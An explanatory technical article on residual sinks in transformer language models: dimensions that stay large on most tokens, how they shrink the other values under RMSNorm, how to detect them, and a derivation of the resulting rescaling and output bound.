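# Residual sinks in transformers: persistently large dimensions and how they rescale the others under RMSNorm

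## What a residual sink is

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In many trained transformers, a few numbers in that list are far larger than the rest, and they appear in the same places for nearly every token and through many layers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, named these places residual sinks, after attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much of a model's attention although they carry little information. Both kinds of sink are part of a normalisation, a step that divides every number by a shared total, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller.

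### The residual stream

A model first turns each token into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers of two sorts: attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which work on each token alone. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds its output to it:

H(i+1) = H(i) + F(H(i))

H(i) is the set of token vectors arriving at layer i, and F is what that layer computes and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel between layers, which each layer reads from and adds to. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a large value added early can persist through most of the model.

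A dimension (papers also write channel or feature) is one coordinate of the residual stream, with a fixed index. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate every vector, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. It is therefore odd that the very large values line up with single coordinates rather than with other directions.

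Most current language models are pre-norm transformers. Each layer normalises a copy of the stream, computes on it, and adds the result to the stream itself, which stays unnormalised. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes this update as H(i+1) = H(i) + F(RMSNorm(H(i))); the shorter formula above includes the normalisation in F. The original transformer normalised after the addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proved that this older arrangement gives large gradients near the output at the start of training, and that moving the normalisation inside the layer keeps gradients well behaved. However, nothing in the pre-norm architecture stops the sum from growing.

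### RMSNorm and its shared denominator

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the normalisation that most of these models use. For a vector h with d dimensions, RMSNorm computes the root-mean-square size of the whole vector, divides each dimension by it, and multiplies each by a learned number of its own, the gain g, which starts training at 1:

RMS(h) = √[(h(1)² + h(2)² + … + h(d)²) / d]

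y(j) = g(j) · h(j) / RMS(h)

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the dimensions first, a step RMSNorm drops to save computation. Because RMSNorm divides every dimension of h by the same denominator, multiplying just one dimension by ten changes every output, although multiplying all of h by ten changes none of them.

With all gains set to 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because its RMS is 1. If the fourth dimension increases to 20, the RMS rises to about 10 and the first three outputs fall from 1 to about 0.1, even though their inputs are still 1. If the fourth dimension increases to 40, those three outputs halve to about 0.05.

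*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of how extreme values develop in training, draws a different conclusion from the same formula. It infers that one coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next layer computes, because the layer's input depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale. In the example, this holds for the output as a whole, since the fourth output stays at about 2 when the fourth coordinate grows from 20 to 40, and the other three outputs were already small. But a layer that mostly ignores the fourth dimension and reads the other three is strongly affected, because its input has halved. The effect therefore depends on how much weight the layer gives to the large dimension, which training can set partly through the gain.

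### Attention sinks and gated attention

Attention also has a shared denominator. For each token, an attention layer scores that token and every earlier one, then passes the scores through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The resulting weights are positive and add up to one, and the layer returns the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reported that models put a surprisingly large share of the weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and named them attention sinks. The paper's explanation is that the weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. When Llama-2-13B ran with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better)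 rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens in memory brought it down to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks did nearly as well, at 5.60, so the content of the sink hardly matters. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink token as one that gets extreme attention and carries little information.

Gated attention gives the model another way to reduce an attention head's output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In their models, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest values in the residual stream fell from an average of 1,053 to 94.

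### One cell or a whole column

Those very large values come in two kinds, which differ in how many tokens they affect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the first kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single number, at one token and one dimension, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short sentence. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was above 2,000, against a median of 0.2. Setting the four to zero destroyed the model's predictions, but setting them to their usual averages changed almost nothing, which suggests that they work as constants.

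A residual sink is a dimension that is persistently large on most tokens. Qiu and colleagues set no cut-off for "large", and the values need not be huge. In Qwen3-Next, no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5, but dimension 1572 is consistently the largest across tokens. An invented model with five dimensions shows the two kinds side by side.

| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
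|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | **1500** | −0.6 | **31** | 0.2 |
| cat | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **28** | 1.1 |
| sat | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | **33** | −0.5 |
| on | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | **30** | 0.8 |
| the | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **29** | −0.9 |
| mat | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 | **32** | 0.4 |

The 1500 is a massive activation: one cell. Dimension 4 is a residual sink: a column. After RMSNorm, with gains at 1, the first token has a value of 2.2 in dimension 2 and less than 0.05 everywhere else, so almost nothing is left of it but the spike. The word "cat" keeps its pattern at a much smaller size. Its value in dimension 5 comes out as 0.09, where without the sink it would have been 1.6. (Five dimensions exaggerate the effect. A real model has thousands of others to set against the sink.)

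Qiu and colleagues found that a single dimension in Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423, exceeds 1,000 on the first token and stays large, at a lower level, on most other tokens.

### Earlier names

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had already reported such dimensions in *BERT Busters* (2021). They called them "outlier dimensions" and found them in BERT and its relatives, an earlier family of transformers that fill in masked words. In BERT-base, they were dimensions 308 and 381 across layers. Two models with the same BERT design, taken from different repositories, had outliers at different indices, so the index itself has no special meaning. Zeroing the 24 normalisation parameters of a single outlier dimension in RoBERTa, a related model, raised its loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

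*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) described "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of XLNet, for example, dimension 667 averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on running large models in 8-bit arithmetic, calls persistently large dimensions "outlier features". It counts a dimension if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, it reports some 150,000 such values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all within six dimensions and affecting about three quarters of token positions. These measurements were taken on the inputs to the attention and feed-forward matrices, which in a pre-norm model come after the normalisation, so outlier features and residual sinks are closely related but perhaps not always the same.

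The 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues already distinguished dimensions that are large on a few tokens from dimensions that are large on most tokens. Using the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these was a dimension that held massive activations. Dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B shows that this separation does not hold in every model. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues added the name "residual sinks" for the dimensions that are large on most tokens, and with it the comparison to attention sinks.

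Older findings are not always easy to classify under the new names. Qiu and colleagues write that the BERT outliers largely correspond to massive activations. But Kovaleva and colleagues found, in what they call a brief experiment, abnormally high values in those dimensions on up to 95% of tokens, which sounds much more like a residual sink.

Usage is still inconsistent. Qiu kept the new term in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues reserve "massive activations" for a few tokens. Many other papers use that phrase for both kinds, or define it so loosely that either would fit. For instance, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) defines massive activations as a handful of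 coordinates with 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude, with no condition on tokens. The fall from 1,053 to 94 under gated attention is also ambiguous, because the figure is the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers, and a residual sink could supply that maximum once the spikes are gone. The safest way to tell which kind a paper means is to check how many tokens the dimension was large on.

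### What depends on them

Qiu and colleagues propose that a model uses a few extreme values, together with the normalisation that acts on them, to set the size of all the other values. They call this outlier-driven rescaling. On this view, a residual sink matters mainly because it increases the denominator of RMSNorm, and its direct contribution to the layer's input matters very little.

The large dimensions cause practical problems whether or not that is right. Researchers often compare two of a language model's internal vectors by cosine similarity, which multiplies them dimension by dimension, adds up the products and divides by the product of their lengths. One very large dimension can supply nearly the whole sum. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from the last layer of XLNet, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 accounted for under 3% of the variation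 in the original ones.

Outlier dimensions cause a similar problem in low-precision arithmetic. A common way to store numbers in 8 bits is to scale them so that the largest becomes 127, then round the rest to whole numbers. If the largest is 60, the steps are nearly half a unit wide and anything below about 0.24 becomes zero. Dettmers and colleagues found that this scheme raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. Keeping the few outlier dimensions in 16 bits and scaling the rest more finely brought it back to 12.45.

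The third concern is training stability, which the large values may both hurt and help. The 2025 paper on gated attention by Qiu and colleagues suggests that its gated models had fewer sudden jumps in training loss because smaller activations lead to smaller rounding errors in BF16, the 16-bit number format used in training. But if outlier-driven rescaling is right, training also relies on the large values, so simply capping them removes something the model was using.

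## Finding residual sinks in a trained model

To find residual sinks, one runs the model on ordinary text, saves the residual stream at every layer, and looks for dimensions that are large almost everywhere. Massive activations also raise the common averages and ratios, so a high score only makes a dimension a candidate. Checking its values token by token and layer by layer shows whether it is a residual sink or a dimension with massive activations.

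### The procedure

A residual sink is large whatever the input, so the text needs to be varied to show this, but it need not be very long. Sun and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a public training corpus. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues used only ten sequences from the same corpus in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which studies Pythia, a family of nine open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their ratio of the largest value to the median varied by only about 4% to 7% between sequences.

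Many models expect a special marker at the start of every text, and leaving it out can change the results. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that three of Google's Gemma models (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) have massive activations only when the marker is present. All the Gemma models in the study also predicted text less well without it. It is therefore better to keep the marker in the input and exclude its position when computing averages later.

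A model with D layers gives D + 1 versions of the residual stream, one before the first layer and one after each layer. Each should be recorded before any RMSNorm is applied, because the gain can hide a sink. In one of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, the gain on the sink dimension falls as low as 0.004 while most others stay near 1, so a recording made after that normalisation would show almost nothing unusual.

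Next comes one average per dimension. For dimension j, Qiu and colleagues take the absolute value at every token and every layer and compute the mean:

A(j) = [1 / (N(D + 1))] · Σₙ Σᵢ |H(i, n, j)|

N is the total number of tokens in the texts, and H(i, n, j) is the value of dimension j for token n after layer i. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out. This may matter little for outliers, since Dettmers and colleagues found that nearly all the outliers they studied were either always positive or always negative. Sorting the dimensions by A(j), from largest to smallest, puts the candidates first. When Qiu and colleagues plot the sorted values, with tokens as rows and dimensions as columns, a residual sink appears as a dark vertical stripe near the left edge.

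The sorting cannot distinguish a dimension with large values across tokens from one with a single enormous value. The invented model in the previous section had both a sink of about 30 in dimension 4 and a spike of 1,500 in dimension 2.

| Measure | Dim. 2 (massive activation) | Dim. 4 (residual sink) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all six tokens | 250.4 | 30.5 |
| Average without the first token | 0.44 | 30.4 |
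| Median over all six tokens | 0.55 | 30.5 |
| First token divided by the average | 6.0 | 1.02 |

Sorting dimensions by their average can put the wrong one first. Qiu and colleagues include the first token in their formula, which does little harm in long texts because a single value of 1,500 adds only 0.37 to the average over 4,096 tokens. The effect is larger in a collection of short prompts, since each prompt has its own first token. Leaving out the first position solves most of the problem. Using the median is safer still, because some models also have massive activations at full stops, line breaks and words such as "and" or "of", as Sun and colleagues found in Mixtral-8x7B.

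For each candidate, one computes the median absolute value over tokens in every layer and compares it with that of a typical dimension in the same layer. A residual sink should be far larger than the other dimensions in most layers and on most tokens. The same dimension should also stand out from text to text. In their search for outlier features, Sun and colleagues accepted a dimension only if it passed on more than 90 of their 100 sequences. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), a study of why some models lose accuracy when stored in fewer bits, required the same dimension to pass on all of 20 random samples.

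### Fixed thresholds

There is no agreed threshold for how large a dimension must be to count as a residual sink. The thresholds of Sun and colleagues, above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median, work well for identifying single large values. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest values at one layer are 1,264 and 781, and the third is 51, which leaves a wide gap for a threshold. But these criteria don't account for how many tokens are affected, and a residual sink can fall well below them. They would miss the one in Qwen3-Next, for example.

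The rule also fails on small models. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues report that the largest value in Pythia-14M is well below 100 and only 83 times the median, yet it stands out from the rest as sharply as in the bigger models. The largest value is 2,350 times the median in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 times in Pythia-12B. They dropped the thresholds and tracked the ratio of the largest value to the median.

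Dettmers and colleagues' rule (a magnitude of 6 in a quarter of the layers and on 6% of the tokens) is closer to what one needs because it counts tokens and layers, but they fitted its numbers to their own models. They chose 6 because their 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once every dimension that reached 6 stayed in 16 bits, and they set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* applied the same rule to models with 6 billion parameters and found no outlier dimensions. Even with the threshold lowered to 4.2, the level at which its smallest model had one, most of the models had none. Those models may really have had no outliers, or the threshold may have been wrong for them, and one cannot tell which from the count alone. The paper also tried a threshold that adapts to the model,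 set at a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean.

### Kurtosis and other relative measures

Kurtosis is a standard measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, adapt it to dimensions. They first compute the root-mean-square size of each dimension over n tokens, then compare fourth powers with squares across the d dimensions:

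s(j) = √[(x(1, j)² + … + x(n, j)²) / n]

Kurtosis = [(1/d) · Σⱼ s(j)⁴] / [(1/d) · Σⱼ s(j)²]²

The score is 1 if all dimensions are the same size and approaches d if one dimension is much larger than the rest. If m equally large dimensions dominate, the score is about d/m. A score near 1,000 in a model with 4,096 dimensions could mean that about four dimensions dominate, but it does not show which ones they are.

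Kurtosis is useful for comparing models or following one through training. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained eleven models of 1.3 billion parameters that differ mainly in how they pass information between tokens. The kurtosis of the residual stream closely tracked how much accuracy each model lost when stored in 4 bits. In the softmax-attention models, they also found one dominant dimension of roughly constant size across tokens and layers, which is a residual sink, though they don't call it that.

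However, this kurtosis is worse than Qiu and colleagues' average at telling the two kinds apart, because squaring gives a single spike more weight. One value of 1,500 among 4,096 tokens gives a root-mean-square size of 23, nearly as much as a dimension that sits at 30 on every token. A second measure, from He and colleagues, avoids this. They divide each token's largest absolute value by its median absolute value, then usually take the mean of these ratios over tokens. They also allow the median over tokens, which ignores a few special tokens. Even with the median, the largest value could be in a different dimension for each token, so one still has to check which dimension it is in.

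Papers also use the word "kurtosis" for different quantities. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) computes it within each dimension, across tokens, after subtracting that dimension's mean. This measure is high for a dimension that is zero except at the first token, but it does not detect one that is 30 on every token. The paper found lower kurtosis in deeper layers and concluded that outlier features do not cause the residual stream's variance to grow with depth. This is reasonable evidence about spikes on individual tokens, but it cannot rule out residual sinks.

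Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, use a rule that suits residual sinks much better. They ran eight models on 50,000 passages of 100 words each and recorded the values at the end of each passage, which excluded first tokens. For a given layer, they ranked the absolute values from all the passages together. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median value lies in the top 1% of that ranking, so it is extreme on at least half of the inputs. The rule works at any model size because it has no absolute threshold, and a few enormous values cannot make a dimension count as an outlier because the rule uses the median. In the last layer, it finds between 4 dimensions (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B).

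The top-1% criterion can flag dimensions even when none is very large, because some values are always in the top 1%. At most 2% of the dimensions can pass, since each needs at least half of its values in the top 1%, but that still allows 102 in a model 5,120 dimensions wide. Macocco and colleagues therefore also report how far the outliers are above the mean, which averages more than eight standard deviations in every model.

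Most of the outliers that Macocco and colleagues find are not residual sinks, because they do not persist. In most of the eight models, the last layer has many more outlier dimensions than earlier layers, and most of those dimensions have ordinary values until near the end of the network. In five of the models, these outliers mainly make the model more likely to predict frequent words. Some of the extra outliers in the last layer may come from where the team recorded the values. They multiply the recorded values directly by the output matrix and trace some of the outliers to the gains of the final normalisation, so they seem to have recorded the last layer after that normalisation. To find residual sinks with their rule, one would apply it to the unnormalised stream at every layer and keep the dimensions that pass in most layers.

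### What Vemula's measurements show

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) proposes three measures that together come close to a full test. The fixed-dimension ratio takes the mean absolute value of each dimension over tokens and divides the largest of these means by their median. Persistence is the fraction of layers in which the same dimension is the top outlier. Start-token concentration is that dimension's magnitude on the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

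Vemula developed them for an experiment on why massive activations exist. One theory is that the residual stream serves two conflicting purposes, as scratch space for the layers and as the source of the model's final answer. On this theory, the extreme values are a makeshift way of keeping something stable in a stream that every layer writes to. Vemula built a model with two streams. Layers can write to the scratch stream and erase from it, but they can only add to the output stream, through a gate. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from the output stream alone. If the theory were right, the output stream should not need outliers.

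The experiment compared this design with a plain pre-norm transformer, with one that also normalises the queries and keys inside attention (QK-norm), and with a version of the two-stream design that had a six times stronger penalty on adding to the output stream. At 290 million parameters, the results were:

| Model and stream | Top dimension | Fixed-dimension ratio | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
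|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 828 | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| QK-norm | 550 | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, output | 22 | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, output, stronger penalty | 22 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |
| Two streams, scratch | 22 | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |

The output stream still developed an outlier, in the same dimension as the scratch stream. The stronger penalty made that outlier more persistent and more concentrated on the first token, although its ratio fell slightly. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, probably because the values are useful. The evidence is limited to one training run per design, on English web text, with no model above 290 million parameters.

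In the plain model, dimension 828 looks more like a residual sink than a massive activation. Its average is 28 times that of the median dimension, and it is the top outlier in 92% of layers. It is also about as large on the first token as on tokens in general, with a start-token concentration of 1.01. A dimension that was large only on the first of 1,000 tokens would have a concentration close to 1,000. This is an interpretation of the published figures, and Vemula calls the dimension a massive activation throughout.

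In the two-stream model, dimension 22 has a concentration of 3.36, which means it is 3.36 times its average on the first token. Over 1,000 tokens, that one token makes up only about 0.3% of the total. The average is seven times the median, so unless the test sequences were very short, nearly all of it must come from the other tokens. Dimension 22 then looks like a residual sink that is larger on the first token. If so, the experiment is evidence about residual sinks more than about massive activations, and it shows that a separate output stream weakens residual sinks without removing them.

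All three measures use averages, so a dimension that is huge on every tenth token and small on the rest could produce the same figures as one that is persistently large. The median over tokens would distinguish the two.

### Layers and falling medians

Qiu and colleagues' formula averages over layers as well as tokens, which can make a late outlier look like a persistent one. Suppose a dimension is at 0.5 after each of the first 39 layers and at 400 after the last. Its average over the 40 layers is about 10.5, the same as for a dimension that stays at 10.5 throughout, but only the second dimension is a residual sink. This is a realistic risk because Macocco and colleagues found outliers in the last layer.

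Early layers can be misleading in a similar way. In the Pythia models, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the first one to three layers and the last one or two behave quite differently from the layers between them. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Ranking the dimensions within each layer, and then counting the layers in which a candidate ranks first, avoids the problem. Vemula's persistence measure does this, but if two sinks alternate as the top dimension, each scores about 0.5, so it is better to count how often a candidate ranks among the top few.

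The ratio of the largest value to the median can rise even while the largest value shrinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracked this ratio at layer 5 of a model with 51 million parameters over 40,000 training steps. The ratio climbed steadily to about 400. The largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the median fell faster (a later section explains why). Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues report that the ratio in the middle layers of Pythia models was still rising when training ended, but this doesn't establish whether those outliers were still growing.

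Sometimes the peak itself grows. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest activation in the Ling-mini model rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. But a maximum over the whole model could belong to either a spike or a column. The remedy is to report the candidate's own magnitude and the median next to any ratio.

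### Four models compared

Qiu and colleagues looked for all three phenomena in four large open models, giving each the same set of texts. The models were DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and two Qwen models from Qiu's own team.

| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Strong, on the first token | Dimensions 1806 and 1423, above 1,000 | Dimension 1423 |
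| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | None prominent (maximum 38.5) | Dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None on real tokens | None | Yes |

A search that looked at maxima alone would treat the two dimensions of Qwen3-235B-A22B alike, although only 1423 is a residual sink.

The other two rows are more informative because both models have a built-in alternative to attention sinks. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of each attention head's softmax, so a head can put its weight there instead of on a real token. Attention sinks weaken in Qwen3-Next and disappear from real tokens in GPT-OSS, and massive activations weaken or disappear with them. Residual sinks remain in both models. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model with linear attention, which has no softmax, massive activations disappeared but residual sinks again remained.

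The GPT-OSS result is partly disputed. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the learned number absorbs attention weight but contributes no value vector, so it cannot supply a constant output as an ordinary sink token can. The paper hypothesises that GPT-OSS therefore still relies on massive activations at the start token, and it shows that attention sinks in the 20-billion-parameter version appear and disappear across layers. Different start tokens or model sizes might explain the disagreement, and recording the activations at the first position in each layer would test this. Neither account casts doubt on the residual sinks.

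So residual sinks do not need attention sinks or massive activations. The survey gives less evidence about how attention sinks and massive activations relate, since both are strong in two of the models and weak or absent in the other two. Other work has changed one without the same change in the other. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a model trained with a modified attention mask had a stronger attention sink than the baseline but much smaller vectors in its residual stream. Vemula also cites a study in which a small change to the softmax removed the attention sink but left the massive activations in place.

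All four models have residual sinks, so the survey cannot show whether a model could have attention sinks or massive activations without them. The three may also affect one another where they occur together. In the softmax models of Nazari and colleagues, removing the dominant dimension from the queries and keys, which decide where attention goes, did far more damage than removing it from the values. Their recurrent models that gradually forget earlier tokens had weaker outliers and depended on them much less. Nazari and colleagues suggest that such models need a dominant dimension less because forgetting already lets them focus on a few tokens, but have not tested this.

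## Calculating how much a sink rescales the other dimensions

How much a persistently large dimension changes a layer's input depends on how large it is relative to all the other dimensions combined, so the change can be small. We can calculate the change from the definition of RMSNorm.

Take one token's vector h, with d dimensions. Let c be its value in the sink dimension and E the sum of the squares of the other d − 1 values. The sink share r is the absolute value of c divided by the length of the whole vector:

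r = |c| / √(c² + E)

So r² is the fraction of the vector's squared length that comes from the sink. RMSNorm divides every value by √[(c² + E)/d], which means that, before the gains, the squares of its outputs always add up to d. The sink takes r²·d of this total and leaves (1 − r²)·d for the other dimensions. Their root-mean-square size is therefore

√[(1 − r²) · d/(d − 1)] ≈ √(1 − r²)

With 1,000 dimensions, the approximation is off by 0.05%. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor in the form 1/√(1 + c²/E), which is often easier to use.

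Suppose that 999 dimensions have size 1 and one more dimension is the sink:

| Sink value c | Sink share r | RMS(h) | Other dimensions after RMSNorm | Sink after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 31.6 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 3.32 | 0.30 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 31.6 | 0.03 | 31.6 |

The sink's own output hardly grows after c = 100 because no normalised value can exceed √d (31.6 here). Sun and colleagues prove this limit in their 2026 paper.

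A sink starts to rescale the other dimensions noticeably when c is around √d times their typical size, so a wider model needs a larger sink for the same effect. With 4,096 dimensions, a sink 64 times the RMS size of the others scales them by 0.71, and one 111 times their RMS size halves them. The ratios in the previous section therefore don't measure a sink's effect on their own. Vemula's plain model had an outlier 28 times as large as the median dimension. If the other dimensions were all about as large as the median, this outlier would scale them by 0.75 in a model with 1,024 dimensions, but only by 0.91 in one with 4,096.

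Massive activations are an extreme case of the same formula. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the largest massive activation shrinks the ordinary values to about 1% of the size they would otherwise have after RMSNorm, assuming those values roughly follow a bell curve. The 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues shows that, as a result, RMSNorm maps this model's tokens with massive activations to almost the same vector, however different they were before.

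If several dimensions are large, c² is the sum of their squares. LayerNorm has nearly the same effect as RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean shifts all the other dimensions equally, which preserves the differences between them, and dividing by the larger standard deviation then shrinks those differences. Cheng and colleagues show that the factor is again close to 1/√(1 + c²/E), with E now measured around the mean of the other dimensions.

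### How layers respond

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect in Wan2.1-1.3B, a transformer that generates video from text. One of its 1,536 dimensions, number 1188, is far larger than the rest. They call it a massive activation but note that, because it is large on most tokens, it matches what Qiu and colleagues call a residual sink.

They overwrote this dimension after block 9 on tokens in the first frame and along the top and bottom of later frames. They then measured how much block 10's attention and feed-forward layers added to the residual stream. Setting the dimension to zero made the additions 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest value on any token reduced the attention output to 0.50 times its normal size and the feed-forward output to 0.52 times.

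These figures fit the formula well. If erasing the sink multiplies the output by 1.3 to 1.5, then c²/E was between 0.69 and 1.25, giving a sink share of 0.64 to 0.75. Multiplying c by 2.5 should then reduce the output to between 0.51 and 0.56 times its normal size, or slightly less on tokens where c started below the maximum. The check is rough because it treats a layer's output as proportional to its input. On the interior tokens that Cheng and colleagues left alone, the feed-forward output hardly changed, as expected when normalisation works on each token separately. The attention output on those tokens rose by 7% or fell by 11%, presumably because attention mixes in values from the altered tokens.

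Not every part of a layer responds in proportion. The value vectors in attention do. Queries and keys also shrink, which evens out the attention weights, unless the model normalises them a second time. SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer in most current language models, multiplies two projections of its input, so halving the input can cut the output to about a quarter. A sink that scales the other dimensions by 0.71 could therefore halve what a SwiGLU layer adds. (The larger denominator also limits the gradients that flow back through RMSNorm, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves.)

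### The gain on the sink dimension

Without gains, the sink is still by far the largest value after RMSNorm. At c = 100 in the example, the sink is 30.2 and each of the others is 0.30, so the sink would dominate the next layer's input. A small gain on the sink dimension can prevent this.

Qiu and colleagues report a lowest gain of 0.004 on dimension 304, the residual sink of a model with 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention. The paper's introduction gives 0.006 as an example. The gain on this dimension differs from 1 in every layer, unlike the gains on most other dimensions. Multiplying 30.2 by 0.004 gives 0.12, so a dimension that went in 100 times larger than the others would come out at less than half their size. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence for outlier-driven rescaling.

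In other models, the gain shrinks large dimensions much less. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* studies a model with 51 million parameters, in which the gain on the dimension with the largest massive activation fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 during training. The eight largest dimensions had gains between 0.65 and 0.84, against a median of about 1.25. A gain of 0.69 would reduce a normalised value of 30.2 only to 21, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary dimension with the median gain. The model is small, and the paper selects its dimensions by their values at a single token, so they may not be residual sinks. But the results show that a very large dimension can have a fairly ordinary gain.

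The gains on the other dimensions aren't always close to 1 either. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training in a 4-bit number format, found gains of about 2 in models with linear attention and often about 100 in models with softmax attention. Gains can also create outliers. In all the models that *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) examined, outlier dimensions first appeared after the first layer's normalisation, and the paper attributes them to the learned gains.

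Small weights in the layer after RMSNorm can also mute a sink, even if its gain is not small. That layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, and one can fold the gains into that matrix without changing the result, as Sun and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. A gain of 1 followed by weights of 0.004 has the same effect as a gain of 0.004 followed by weights of 1. To measure how much of the sink a layer reads, one should multiply the sink's gain by the overall size of the weights applied to it, and compare the result with the same product for other dimensions.

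### A bound on the output, and its proof

Qiu and colleagues combine the sink share and the gain in a bound on the size of the whole output y. Let G be the largest absolute gain, and suppose that the sink's gain is at most ε times G. Then

RMS(y) ≤ G · √[(1 − r²) + ε²r²]

When ε is below 1, the right-hand side falls as r grows.

To prove this, first divide h by its length, which gives v(j) = h(j)/√(c² + E). The squares of v add up to 1, with r² from the sink and 1 − r² from the other dimensions. RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d, so each output is y(j) = √d · g(j) · v(j), and the mean of the squared outputs is

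RMS(y)² = Σⱼ g(j)² · v(j)²

The sink's term in this sum is at most ε²G²r². In every other term, g(j)² is at most G², so those terms add up to at most G²(1 − r²). Adding these two limits and taking the square root gives the bound.

At the start of the printed proof, Qiu and colleagues mistakenly define their rescaled vector as h divided by its RMS. They then give its sink value as r and the sum of its other squares as 1 − r², which are the values for h divided by its length. Dividing by the RMS would give √d·r and d(1 − r²). The remaining steps use the length, so the bound is right.

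The actual RMS of the output can be smaller than the upper bound. In the example with c = 100, if the sink's gain is 0.004 and all the others are 1, the bound and the actual RMS are both 0.30. If one of the other gains rises to 100, the bound rises to 30, but the actual RMS is only about 1. Gains that large occur in softmax models, so the bound can be very loose in practice.

Anyone who has the model can skip the bound, because the sum in the proof also gives an exact formula. Write g(s) for the sink's gain, and ḡ² for the average squared gain of the other dimensions, weighted by their squared values:

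RMS(y) = √[ḡ²(1 − r²) + g(s)²r²]

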